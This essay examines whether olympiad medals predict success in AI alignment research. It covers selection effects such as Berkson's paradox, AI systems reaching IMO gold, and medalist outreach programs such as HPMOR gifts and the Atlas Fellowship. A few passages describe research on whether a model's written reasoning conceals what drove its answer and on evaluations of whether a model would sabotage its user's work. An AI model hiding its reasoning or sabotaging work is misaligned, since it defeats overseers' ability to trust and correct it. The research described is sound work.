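Whether this works depends on what the selection is based on. In the standard bell-curve model, selecting people only by their adult performance changes a correlation $r$ to

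$$r'=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the spread of adult performance in the selected group divided by its spread in the whole population. Since $u$ can't be negative, a positive correlation gets weaker but stays positive. Psychologists call this weakening "restriction of range." Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, warn that it can make a real link between ability and performance seem to vanish in a study that includes only experts.

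Selecting people by the sum of their early and adult performance has a much larger effect. The table starts from a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population.

| People selected | Selected by adult performance only | Selected by early and adult performance equally |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.23 | −0.33 |
| Top 1% | 0.18 | −0.55 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.15 | −0.66 |

*Correlation between early and adult performance among the selected people.*

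When only the top 1% get in, giving early performance about 8% as much weight as adult performance is enough to reverse the correlation.

Selecting a narrow band makes the reversal stronger. *Berkson Goes to College* describes a hypothetical college that admits students with a combined SAT score of at least 1220 but loses those with 1320 or more to better colleges. Math and verbal scores are positively related among all students, but at this college their correlation is about −0.8. The review's lower groups also have an upper limit, since they consist of nominees who did not win and national-class athletes who did not become world-class.

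In a Hacker News discussion in January 2026, the user akoboldfrying objected that Berkson's paradox requires selection on both traits, whereas the review seemed to select people only by their adult achievements. Another user, MontyCarloHall, agreed about the requirement but replied that the researchers appeared to have pooled people who were elite as children, as adults or both. That misreads the most important comparisons, in which Nobel laureates, nominees and top chess players all qualified through their adult achievements.

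The objection would fail if nothing else had affected who was in these groups. In the same model with a correlation of 0.5, the top 1 in 10,000 adults would have performed better early on than the rest of the top 1 in 1,000, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. But in sport, science and chess, Güllich and colleagues found the higher group about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations behind on their measures of early progress.

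They raise a version of this argument in their review, where they consider whether their results could come from restriction of range or from regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. They answer that neither could produce a negative relationship, or explain why the same kind of practice goes with better results in juniors but worse results in adults. In the bell-curve model they are right about both. But their answer doesn't address selection that depends on both early and adult performance.

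### Which comparisons depend on early success

Early success can affect who is in a group even when nobody selects on it deliberately, because people who start slowly often leave. An invented example shows how. Suppose that 1,100 scientists have the ability to reach one of two levels:

| | World-class potential | National-class potential |
|---|---|---|
| Fast starters | 60 | 500 |
| Slow starters | 40 | 500 |
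| Share who started fast | 60% | 50% |
| Slow starters who stay in science | 30 | 100 |
| Share who started fast, among those who stay | 67% | 83% |

Fast starters are more common among scientists with world-class potential than among those with national-class potential. But most slow starters with national-class potential never get a permanent job, while most slow starters with world-class potential do something impressive enough to stay in science. Someone who studied only the scientists who stayed would find that the best had started more slowly than the rest, and might tell universities to stop hiring fast starters.

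This could easily have happened with the Nobel nominees and the German prizewinners. Nominators and prize committees judge a scientist's reputation, which often rests partly on early work. An early scholarship or professorship brings the money and students needed to build that reputation. A slow starter might need an exceptional discovery to be considered. The review's data can't show how strong this effect was, but the 8% figure suggests that even a weak one could be enough.

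It is also plausible for athletes. Junior results bring places in national squads, coaching and funding, so an athlete with poor junior results has less reason to continue unless they improve quickly. Güllich and colleagues compare the careers of 508 world-class and 420 national-class athletes, all of whom continued. How much this matters would depend on how each original study found its athletes.

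Chess meets the condition least well, because a world ranking depends on recent games, not childhood results. Players who reached the world's top three peaked 48 rating points higher than players who reached only fourth to tenth, but at age 14 they had been rated 62 points lower. With a 62-point gap, the stronger player can expect to score about 59% against the weaker one, so the future top-three players were not slow starters by any ordinary standard. Viswanathan Anand, whom Güllich and colleagues list among people who seemed less remarkable when young, was India's national champion at 16 and world junior champion at 17.

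The chess comparison includes only 24 players, 15 in the higher group and 9 in the lower. Güllich and colleagues estimate that the higher group progressed more slowly by 0.56 standard deviations, judging by when they became grandmasters. With so few players, the 95% range runs from roughly −0.3 to 1.4, so there may be no difference. Differences between generations could also affect the comparison. Anand turned 14 in 1983, when young players had no strong chess computers to train with, so his rating at that age isn't comparable with that of someone born in 2000.

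The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* tests the selection explanation with simulations and with long-term records from chess and athletics. It finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse predictors, and that the result depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. Selection is therefore a serious alternative to the review's explanation, though the preprint doesn't prove that selection produced all of the review's results. Gelman first endorsed Dimakis's criticism of the review, then added that it had been unfair to attack it for presenting interesting descriptive data. He remained skeptical of the review's suggestion that the same principles govern high achievement everywhere.

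Mathematics offers a better test, because the IMO recorded contestants' scores before anyone knew how their careers would turn out. In Agarwal and Gaule's data, early stars seem to be more overrepresented among Fields medalists than among the larger group of mathematicians invited to speak at the international congress, which is the opposite of the review's pattern. IMO gold medalists with mathematics doctorates were about 20 times as likely to give an invited talk as the average mathematics graduate, and about 50 times as likely to win the Fields Medal as even graduates of the top ten departments.

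This test is far from conclusive because there are so few Fields medalists, but it measures teenage performance, unlike any of the review's comparisons of Nobel laureates.

### The Google remark about programming contests

A much-repeated remark by Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, seems to show the same kind of reversal for programming contests. In a talk on how computers learn, he described the company's attempt to use machine learning to predict which employees would do well. *Berksons paradox* (2015) quotes him as saying that winning a programming contest was "a negative factor for performing well on the job." Norvig suggested that contest winners were used to solving problems quickly and moving on, while people did better at the job if they took their time and made sure things were right.

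The data covered only people whom Google had hired, so selection could explain the result, which many readers took to mean that contest programmers make bad engineers. *Berksons paradox* gives an example in which candidates have a contest score and a job score, each from 0 to 100, and are hired if the two add up to at least 150. If the scores are unrelated and evenly spread, their correlation among those hired is −0.5.

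*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) simulates programmers whose contest skill and job ability are positively related. When a company hires only on job ability, the correlation among its employees is still positive, at almost 0.2. When it gives contest skill too much weight in hiring, the correlation becomes negative. Even then, the company shouldn't ignore contests, because employers can't observe job ability directly and any measure related to it deserves some weight.

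There is some evidence that Google did give contests too much weight. In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow (2017) recalls that Google hired him as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good result in Google's own contest, Code Jam. He later became Code Jam's engineering lead, so he isn't neutral, and he warns that part of his account is hearsay.

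He also describes two problems with the model, which a team at Google built in the mid-2000s. It recorded only whether people had taken part in contests, so it treated the winner of a major international contest the same as someone who had lost a minor regional one. Its inputs were also correlated, so the score for any single input could be misleading. If contest participants tended to have another quality that the model rewarded, participation could get a negative score even though participants as a group did well.

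Norvig later withdrew the claim, writing on Hacker News that the correlation had appeared in a small initial dataset and disappeared with more data. The explanations based on selection, like Norvig's own story about hasty programmers, were therefore explaining a correlation that was probably due to chance. A clever statistical explanation deserves as much caution as the finding it explains, especially when the data cover only a few people, as they do for chess.

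The corrected result doesn't show that contest skill is useless either. If Google already used contests to decide whom to hire, the correlation could be near zero among its employees but positive among applicants. Google would have had to hire some applicants at random to find out.

### Whether programs should avoid the top performers

Güllich and colleagues recommend choosing young people whose early performance is "above-average, but not top," and who have practiced several disciplines. They say top early performance is "not a sensible selection criterion."

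Their own figures for sport suggest that this advice is poor for a program with few places. In the invented population, 18% of the 950 junior internationals reach the senior level. The other 438 successful athletes come from the remaining 99,050. Even if all 438 had been in the better half of that group, only 0.9% of that half would succeed. If all 438 had been in the top tenth of all young athletes, the success rate for that tenth, excluding the junior internationals, would be 4.8%, about a quarter of the junior internationals' rate.

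For a program that wanted only the very greatest performers, the advice could be right only if the reversal at the top were enormous, because it would have to outweigh the early stars' advantage. Even if senior internationals who had been junior internationals were only half as likely as the others to become world champions, a junior international would still be about 20 times as likely to become one as the average young athlete who had never competed at that level.

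Breadth could be a useful additional criterion. To match the junior internationals' success rate, a program would have to narrow the other 99,050 athletes to about 2,400 while keeping all 438 who later succeeded. No one has shown that a record of varied interests can do that, for athletes or for scientists. A recruiter choosing among medalists could reasonably prefer one who had also tried a research project or studied another subject seriously, since doing so has no downside and the experience may show what the student enjoys.

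The review's warning about incentives is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on the disputed negative relationship. Programs and scholarships that reward early results give parents and teachers a reason to start children sooner and make them specialize years before selection. If AI safety funders made olympiad medals the main way to get their support, some students would spend another year on contest problems instead of learning to program a neural network or finding out whether they like research.

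## How far contest skill carries over to alignment research

The follow-up studies cover mathematicians, prizewinning scientists and people with high childhood test scores. None covers alignment research, so the second premise, that medals also predict success in alignment research, depends mostly on how similar the two kinds of work are.

### A contest problem and an alignment question

The sixth problem of the 1988 IMO, which four Australian number theorists failed to solve, takes only a few lines to state. The task is to prove that if $a$ and $b$ are positive integers and $ab+1$ divides $a^2+b^2$, then the quotient is a perfect square. For example, when $a=8$ and $b=2$, the quotient is $68/17=4$.

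The solution is also short. Call the result $k$ and suppose that it is not a perfect square. Of all the pairs that give this $k$, take the one with the smallest sum, and let $a$ be the larger number if they differ. Then $a$ is one solution of the quadratic equation $x^2-kbx+b^2-k=0$. The two solutions of this equation add up to $kb$ and multiply to $b^2-k$, so the other one is

$$c = kb-a = \frac{b^2-k}{a}$$

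The first expression shows that $c$ is a whole number. It can't be zero, because $k$ would then equal $b^2$, a perfect square. It can't be negative either, because the left side of the quadratic would be positive. The second expression shows that $c$ is smaller than $a$. So $c$ and $b$ are positive integers that give the same $k$ and have a smaller sum, which contradicts the choice of $a$ and $b$. Therefore $k$ must be a perfect square.

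Finding this argument is very hard, but it helps a lot that the contestant knows the statement is true and that a teenager can prove it in an afternoon with school mathematics. Any competent marker can then check the proof.

For comparison, one question alignment researchers work on is whether the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer reflects what actually produced the answer. Developers would like to read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

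A researcher first has to decide whether this question deserves months of work, and then has to define "reflect" in a way that can be measured. One common experiment adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favors answer C. The researcher records whether the model switches to C and whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Suppose the model switches on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 60 of those cases, or 30%. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so a second run without the hint might show that 50 of the switches would have happened anyway. The hint then caused about 150 switches, and if all 60 mentions came from these, the model mentioned the hint in 40% of the switches it caused.

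No answer key gives the right percentage or shows whether 40% is high enough for developers to rely on the text. A harmless hint may also be a poor substitute for a case in which a model has an incentive to conceal something, and two good researchers could disagree about that for a long time.

Even in mathematics, people disagree about whether contests are good preparation for research. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports a common complaint that contest problems always have answers, while research problems may not. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist with two IMO golds, told the magazine that contests taught him to stay with one problem for many hours while almost certainly stuck, which he said is what research math is like.

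Tsimerman's career partly supports both sides. His persistence clearly carried over to research, but when he reached Princeton at about 18, he had to ask his adviser, Peter Sarnak, for a problem to work on. Sarnak kept giving him very hard ones, mostly so that he would fail and learn where the difficulties were. By the end of his doctorate he had proved an important result but still wasn't sure he could set his own research agenda. He then looked for areas where his tools gave him an advantage over the specialists, which led him and two colleagues to prove Griffiths' conjecture in 2018. So one of the best contestants in the world needed years of practice and an excellent adviser to learn how to choose problems. His field also had a long list of well-known open questions, which alignment largely lacks.

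### The 2012 case for medal-level recruits

The early case for medalists came from people who expected alignment research to be mathematics. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Muehlhauser describes the researchers the Singularity Institute would need to build a "Friendly AI," a very powerful AI with goals that are safe for humanity. Their mathematical skill should be "probably at the IMO medal-winning level," because they would have to invent a lot of new mathematics. His companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, adds that the institute wanted better decision theories, formal accounts of how an agent should choose between actions.

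The argument that contest skill carries over is reasonable for the mathematical alignment research of 2012. There were no capable language models to experiment on, so researchers made progress by writing definitions and proving theorems, and IMO scores predict who will prove theorems.

But mathematical skill was only one of six requirements. Recruits also had to be trustworthy, altruistic, determined, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risk from AI. Muehlhauser thought that the number of people on Earth who met all six might be "very close to 0," so the institute would have to create some. It would start with people with the mathematical ability, since he thought this was the hardest of the six to change. It would teach them about AI risk and rationality, concentrate on the few who became committed, and try out the best for three months.

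A simple calculation shows why he expected so few. If a third of the 349 medalists in 2026 met each of the other five requirements, and the requirements were unrelated, only one or two medalists would meet all five. A team that lowered the mathematical cutoff to admit ten times as many people could expect up to ten times as many candidates with the right character. A very high cutoff on one trait therefore leaves few suitable candidates when the job requires several others.

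One commenter on the post, a medalist at another science olympiad, similarly argued that contests may find bright mathematicians, but that medalists are no more altruistic or committed than other people. The commenter said two former teammates were studying medicine "to make money." Muehlhauser replied that he had meant a level of ability, which people can have without the medal. Another commenter, who had helped choose students for the summer program SPARC, agreed that most people at that level have no medal. This commenter still preferred contests because they seemed to produce far fewer false positives than almost any other evidence available before a research career begins. The commenter gave no data. The claim is plausible for mathematical ability, but it doesn't answer the objection about motives.

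Other commenters doubted that mathematics was the right skill. One wanted more people with philosophical ability on the team, because a single philosopher would have nobody to catch his mistakes. He or she also thought recruits should habitually suspect flaws in ideas. Another pointed out that the Wright brothers' most powerful tool was a wind tunnel. A third replied that some technologies, such as public-key cryptography, began as pure mathematics, and that a team without mathematicians might not notice the result it needed.

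The choice of research problems mattered even more, because recruiting people ideally suited to the wrong problems would have achieved little. In a 2013 conversation published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky asked whether the institute's technical problems were likely to add value and whether it was engaging the most important community.

Muehlhauser also wanted young recruits because he believed people get worse at inventing mathematics as they age. A commenter on the companion post cited a 1988 review, which found that mathematicians' output peaks in their late twenties or early thirties and later falls below a quarter of its maximum, while the average quality of each contribution hardly changes. The same commenter then recalled citing other studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive, so even people sympathetic to this part of the argument had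 not settled it.

### What alignment researchers do now

Much alignment research now consists of experiments on trained models, so it resembles wind tunnel testing more than it did in 2012. Contest skill is probably more useful for some kinds of alignment work than for others.

| Kind of work | Example | Likely use of contest skill |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Proving that a group of AI agents will stay within set limits | High, especially for mathematics |
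| Interpretability | Finding the internal computations that lead a model to give a false answer | Moderate: mathematics helps, but much of the work is exploring and ruling out explanations |
| Training experiments | Testing whether honesty learned on one task carries over to others | Moderate for informatics: there is a lot of programming, but few neat puzzles |
| Evaluations | Designing a test of whether a model would sabotage its user's work | Low to moderate: the main difficulty is deciding what to measure |
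| Research strategy | Deciding which possible failures of future systems to study first | Low |

*The last column is an inference from what the work involves. There seem to be no measurements of it.*

The theoretical work still has advocates. Tsimerman thinks mathematicians can help explain how systems of AI agents behave, and can prove that those systems won't act in unintended ways. If he is right, some alignment research will look like the work Muehlhauser had in mind, and people who are very good at proofs will have an advantage in it.

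Informatics medalists program quickly and well, but contests may not fully prepare them for the programming that alignment experiments require. An IOI contestant writes a short program and soon gets a score from an automatic grader. A researcher may work on the same code for months, and a mistake in it can produce a believable but false result. In Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), Beth Barnes recalls an internship in which she spent most of a summer on an apparent problem with an algorithm that was really a simple bug she had introduced at the start. Barnes, who later ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, now prefers simple tools that she understands well, even when this means writing much more code. Contests give students little reason to learn that habit, since nobody has to maintain a contest program afterward.

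### Medals among alignment researchers

The most direct evidence would be the contest records of alignment researchers, but nobody appears to have published them. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers, mainly their demographics, personalities and views. Adding a question about contests to a survey of that size would give a first estimate of the share of alignment researchers who have medals. If 10 of the 125 had them, the share would be 8%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 14%. Finding out whether medalists are better at alignment would also require comparing their work with that of colleagues who have no medals.

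Without such data, advocates tend to name people. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, won an IMO silver medal. Tsimerman announced in July 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). Even a longer list of such names would prove little. Suppose 4,000 people had won IMO medals over twenty years and someone found 12 of them in alignment research. That rate of 0.3% might be far above the rate for other people with mathematics or computer science degrees, or no higher, and the list wouldn't be enough to tell which.

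Another problem with lists of medalists at AI companies is that many of the medalists work on making AI more capable. For example, Alex Wei, who won gold at the IOI, led the OpenAI project that reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO. Deedy Das's count of medalists at OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't separate capabilities work from alignment work.

Two researchers' careers show that contest skill isn't necessary for alignment research. Lawrence Chan deliberately avoided science and mathematics at school and never entered an olympiad. The organizer of a 2015 workshop told him that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. By 2023 he was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center and had worked on more than five papers in a year that he was proud of. Scott Emmons, a doctoral student at an alignment center at Berkeley, had once been turned down for an internship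 there and had been rejected by the trading firm Jane Street in its final round. He told Chan that he doesn't shine in interviews that require solving problems on the spot, a skill close to what contests test. But Chan was collecting these stories to encourage people, and anyone who left the field after similar rejections would not appear among them, so they don't show how often people without contest skill succeed.

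### One researcher's ratings of 60 juniors

Chan's post also contains a rare comparison of early impressions of alignment researchers with how they turned out. An anonymous senior safety researcher listed people they had met before 2021 who were then junior or new to the field. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up their work. The post gives results for the 60 who were junior and already motivated by AI safety when the researcher met them.

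On a ten-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people with the highest current ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average." The researcher concluded, "it seems like I'm pretty bad at identifying great people from a single meeting."

The tiny average change shows only that the rises and falls canceled out. The standard deviation tells us more, and it is large, because most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. How well the early ratings predicted the later ones depends on how widely the ratings themselves varied, which the post doesn't report. If both sets had the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation between them was

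$$r = 1-\frac{1.37^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The correlation would be 0.06 with a standard deviation of 1, making the early impressions nearly useless, but 0.58 with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is quite good for a single meeting. Either standard deviation is possible with ratings mostly between 5 and 8.

This evidence is limited because it relies on one researcher's memory. The researcher reconstructed the early ratings years later, knowing how people had turned out, and hindsight probably made them match the later ratings more closely than they should. The later ratings are also one person's opinion, and someone who preferred different research might have put other people at the top. The researcher's initial underrating of the two strongest people is believable, since hindsight would tend to hide such a mistake.

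The ratings don't include contest results, so they aren't evidence against using medals to select researchers. If senior researchers' impressions are unreliable, recruiters have more reason to want an objective score, which could strengthen the case for medals. But nobody has shown that medals predict success in alignment research.

### When AI can win the contest

AI has changed the value of contest skill faster than anyone could study the change. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO problems, enough for gold. Three former IMO medalists graded each of the OpenAI model's proofs, according to xquant. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored a perfect 42, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched it. Das gave the 2026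 problems to four other models, and all of them scored 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

AI produced research results within a year of its first gold-level olympiad scores. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from every field of mathematics, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). In an interview published in December 2025, the Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026, he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

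AI could reduce the advantage of solving technical problems quickly. In an invented example, a research project takes 100 days, with 60 spent on well-defined technical problems and 40 on choosing the question, designing the study and interpreting the results. Someone who solves technical problems twice as fast finishes in 70 days, which saves 30%. If AI cuts the technical part to 5 days for everyone, the project takes 45 days, and being twice as fast at that part saves only 2.5 days, or about 6%. Being twice as fast at the other 40 days of work would save 20 days, or 44%.

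Many mathematicians expect this kind of shift. Tsimerman has imagined that a mathematician given an oracle that can settle any statement but can't make definitions would immediately ask it a thousand questions. *Calabi-Yau at 50* points out that all the results it tabulates began with mathematicians who cared about the question. According to *From Solvers to Research*, Terence Tao warns that AI may produce proofs faster than people can verify, explain and absorb them.

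In mathematics, software is taking over part of the checking too. Mathematicians increasingly trust Lean, a programming language whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Alignment experiments have no equivalent, because no compiler can determine whether a harmless hint fairly tests whether a model would hide its intentions. Human judgment will therefore probably stay valuable longer in experimental alignment work than in pure mathematics, though this is an inference, and AI may also get better at judging experiments.

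The opposing view is that people can't check work they couldn't have done themselves. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes Jess Werk's argument that a doctoral student who can't produce mathematics can't supervise it. This matters more in alignment, where a researcher may be using one AI system to analyze the honesty of another and needs to notice when the analysis is wrong. Medalists have already checked some AI work, including the OpenAI model's IMO proofs. But a contest proof is either complete or has a gap, so grading one is much easier than judging an experiment.

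A medal may also be evidence of broader abilities than problem solving, such as learning quickly or reasoning carefully. People with higher IMO scores tend to give more invited congress talks and win more Fields Medals, which mathematicians earn partly by choosing good problems. However, the mathematicians studied had to find proofs without AI. If high scorers did better mainly because they found proofs faster, their advantage should shrink now that AI can find proofs, but most of it should survive if they were more able in general. The existing data can't separate these explanations, and the students who won medals in 2025 have barely started university.

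Some of the advantage probably carries over to alignment research, because years of careful reasoning about hard problems are likely to help with more than solving similar problems. A medal is therefore a good reason to look closely at an applicant for theoretical work and a weaker reason for experimental work. Neither judgment is based on direct evidence from alignment research.

Muehlhauser's plan begins with a medal and ends with a three-month trial, which would test choosing, building and interpreting more directly than the medal. But Barnes found that extended work trials left her very uncertain about whom to hire. She cared most about how fast people would improve, and their results depended heavily on things like whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them.

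## Programs that recruited olympiad students, and what became of them

A work trial is only useful with people who want the work, and most medalists have probably never considered AI safety. The third premise of the recruiting argument is that early contact can interest them in it. Over the past decade or so, groups have tried summer camps, scholarships, online courses and free copies of a novel. They usually counted applications and asked students what they thought of the program. None seems to have published a count of participants who became AI safety researchers or an estimate of how many would have done so anyway.

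### Summer camps in reasoning

The oldest of these programs are two summer camps for mathematically able teenagers, SPARC (the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition) and ESPR (the European Summer Program on Rationality). SPARC is free for students. The camps teach what their organizers call rationality, such as how to weigh evidence and notice mistakes in one's own thinking. Neither is a course in AI safety, but students may hear about it there because the camps share staff and friends with AI safety organizations.

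By early 2023 SPARC had run for nearly a decade, and many alumni of the two camps had gone to universities such as MIT, Stanford and Oxford. This is weak evidence that the camps changed anything, because students good enough at mathematics to get into SPARC are also likely to get into MIT. Comparing alumni with applicants the camps narrowly rejected would be more informative.

One grantmaker who had taken part in SPARC events described the students as altruistic, helpful to each other and ambitious to improve the world. This seems to contradict the olympiad medalist who told Muehlhauser in 2012 that medalists are no more altruistic than other people. Both could be right, because teenagers who choose to spend part of their summer learning to reason better, among people who talk about improving the world, may differ a good deal from olympiad teammates who stayed at home.

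### A novel for olympiad medalists

The grantmaker made that observation while defending a much cheaper idea, a $28,000 grant for Mikhail Yagudin to give medalists at two olympiads a set of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. It was one of 23 grants, totaling $923,150, recommended in early 2019 by the Long-Term Future Fund, which uses donations to try to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The book is a novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. It is free online and is not about AI.

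Yagudin expected to reach about 650 students, some 200 at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and 450 at the 2020 IMO in St. Petersburg, at $43 per student for four hardcover volumes totaling about 2,000 pages. The fund later explained, mistakenly, that the 650 were everyone who took part and that all of them counted as medalists. The IMO lists 616 contestants and 316 medals for 2020, so 450 sets would have been more than the medalists needed but not enough for every contestant.

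The fund manager who recommended the grant argued first that the novel changes people. Its characters form hypotheses, test them and abandon the ones that fail, and they care about the future of humanity. A substantial number of leading people in the manager's own community, including some of the grantmakers, had joined it through the book. This is evidence about the share of leading people who came through the book, but a funder buying copies needs to know the share of readers who go on to do such work. The novel has had hundreds of thousands of readers. If 200 out of 400,000 had gone on to work on the long-term future, the expected number from 650 average readers would be about 0.3. Medalists may well be more receptive than average readers, but nobody knew by how much.

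The manager also thought that mathematical olympiads select strongly for IQ and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity, and that contestants are young enough to change direction. A commenter cited Agarwal and Gaule's fifty-to-one ratio for Fields Medals, but it supports only the first premise and is not evidence about whether a novel can change someone's plans.

The manager said the weakest part of the case was the team, which the fund knew little about. The manager was somewhat reassured by the belief that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC and with the group that had printed a successful Russian edition of the novel. Mikhail Samin, who organized that edition, later said there had been no such coordination.

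One reader wrote a long reply arguing that the grant fell far short of the standards of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the best ways of doing good. The reader argued that if the organizers wanted to bring medalists into the movement, several books explained it directly for much less than $43, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. If they wanted to teach reasoning, the reader thought olympiad medalists needed the lessons less than almost anyone. The reader also objected that the organizers had apparently promised the prizes before they had the money.

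Yagudin replied to the last point that he had only asked the contests whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor. Other defenders said that recruiting had never been the aim and it would be wrong to press school students to join a movement. The contest organizers had read and liked the novel, and would not have handed out advocacy material. As for reasoning, the defenders distinguished solving a set problem from thinking clearly about which questions matter.

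That distinction is sound and is the main reason to doubt that contest skill carries over fully to alignment research. But the defenders had no evidence that reading a novel improves this kind of judgment, and the critic was right that the case rested on intuition. The manager largely conceded this, saying the argument would make sense to someone who knew the field but might not convince an independent observer.

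Several people who liked the idea worried that a teenager might start a 200-page book out of curiosity but leave a 2,000-page one on the shelf. They suggested printing only the first 17 chapters or dividing the novel into six thinner volumes. The manager preferred the full set because it felt like a real prize and people could lend it to friends, but thought the choice was close. Yagudin had no time to compare versions before the Kyiv contest and said he would consider the suggestions for the IMO.

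Such a comparison could have shown which version students read, but not much about their careers. If half of the 650 students had received the novel, and 3% of them had later gone into AI safety compared with 2% of the rest, the difference would be about three people, which could easily be chance. Even with a perfect design, a single round of gifts is too small to test the effect on careers, which was the outcome the funders cared about most.

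A private donor, not the fund, paid for the books. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that had to approve the fund's recommendations, could not finish its checks before Yagudin needed the money.

The pandemic then disrupted the second half of the plan. The organizers postponed the 2020 IMO from July to September and then made it virtual, according to the IMO's *61st International Mathematical Olympiad* site. Contestants from 105 countries competed between September 19 and 28, with St. Petersburg running the event remotely. A commenter in a 2025 forum discussion wrongly called the contest cancelled, and said that most of the money should have gone back. The books could not be handed out in person at a prize-giving, and there seems to be no public account of whether contestants received any by mail, or of how many girls read the copies meant for Kyiv.

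### Fifteen hundred readers in Russia

Samin's project was much larger and used no money from effective altruism funders. He crowdfunded the Russian edition and printed 21,000 three-volume copies. In December 2022 his group began sending copies to winners of Russian and international olympiads who asked for one. Many also received *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on keeping AI under control, or *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. In an earlier request for suggestions, *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian* (HPMOR is the novel's usual abbreviation), the group expected to have Russian material on only one cause, AI alignment.

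By January 2025 the group had contact details for about 1,500 current and former students who had won olympiads in mathematics, informatics, physics, chemistry or biology and had received the novel. More than 60 of them were IMO or IOI medalists. Samin's *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (2025) puts the average cost of delivering a copy at about $5, or some $7,500 for all 1,500 students, not counting printing. Most of the 15,000 copies distributed by then had gone to people who backed the crowdfunding campaign. Another 2,126 had gone to libraries, and about 6,000 were left over.

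The only follow-up was an email telling some of the students still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship program in California, and a couple of them won places. Samin had no time to do more and asked for a Russian speaker who understood AI risk to take over. He suggested going through the IMO and IOI medalists by hand, sending the most promising a short explanation and offering each a call. He thought this would be a slightly better use of time for most Russian-speaking alignment researchers than their own research.

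Two IMO medalists who joined the discussion disagreed about the plan. One said that reading the novel ten years earlier had helped lead them to a career in AI safety, and thought the plan very sensible. The other doubted that medalists were an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the book to potential alignment researchers. Samin said that nearly everyone of Russian origin now working on AI safety had come to it through the novel, and that an IOI gold medalist had recently contacted him while working through a technical course in the field. If he is right about the Russians, the novel influenced nearly all of a small group, but there must still be a very large number of Russian readers who never got involved in AI safety.

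Tracing the 1,500 recipients would give a hit rate, and the contact details make that feasible. It would not show what the gift had changed, because the recipients had asked for the book, some after already reading it, and were probably more interested in its ideas than other olympiad winners were. In May 2026 Samin published survey data on what Russian olympiad winners think of the novel. Those opinions are reasonable to collect, but they don't show which careers the students chose, since a student who loves the book may still go to work for a trading firm.

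### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship spent far more on each student. In its launch announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, it offered about 100 teenagers from around the world a $50,000 scholarship and an all-expenses-paid summer program. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant in March 2022, then added $1.8 million that December and $2 million later, for a total of $8.8 million. The EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* lists a further $5 million from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

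According to the website that carries the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), Atlas treated olympiad medals and high SAT scores as signs of intellectual ability, but applicants also had to show some mixture of curiosity, initiative and willingness to change their minds. They wrote short answers to unusual questions and then had one or two video interviews. In the first puzzle on the form, Aisha is analyzing Brett's genes, Brett is analyzing Carmen's and Carmen is analyzing Darius's. Brett has a certain gene, Aisha and Darius don't, and nobody knows whether Carmen does. The question is whether anyone with the gene is analyzing someone without it. The answer is yes, because Brett is if Carmen lacks the gene, and Carmen is if she has it.

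Fellows spent 11 days together, mostly in Berkeley. The main classes covered reasoning, markets, mathematical modeling, integrity and taking initiative. The program had a special focus on AI in 2023, but risks from advanced AI were an elective that year, along with climate change, game theory and ending poverty. Open Philanthropy made the grants as part of its work to build up the community of people trying to prevent global catastrophes, so it hoped students would make careers in a fairly specific field that was only one part of the course.

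Atlas ran five of these programs in 2022, with 111 fellows from 18 countries, according to its website. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, which draws on the organization's tax filings, gives 106 students and a program cost of $2.9 million, or about $27,000 each. That total is too small to include a $50,000 scholarship for every student. Adding the scholarship brings the cost to roughly $77,000 per fellow, slightly below a critic's early 2023 estimate of $80,000 to $90,000. Atlas was still paying scholarships in 2024, when fellows claimed about $688,000.

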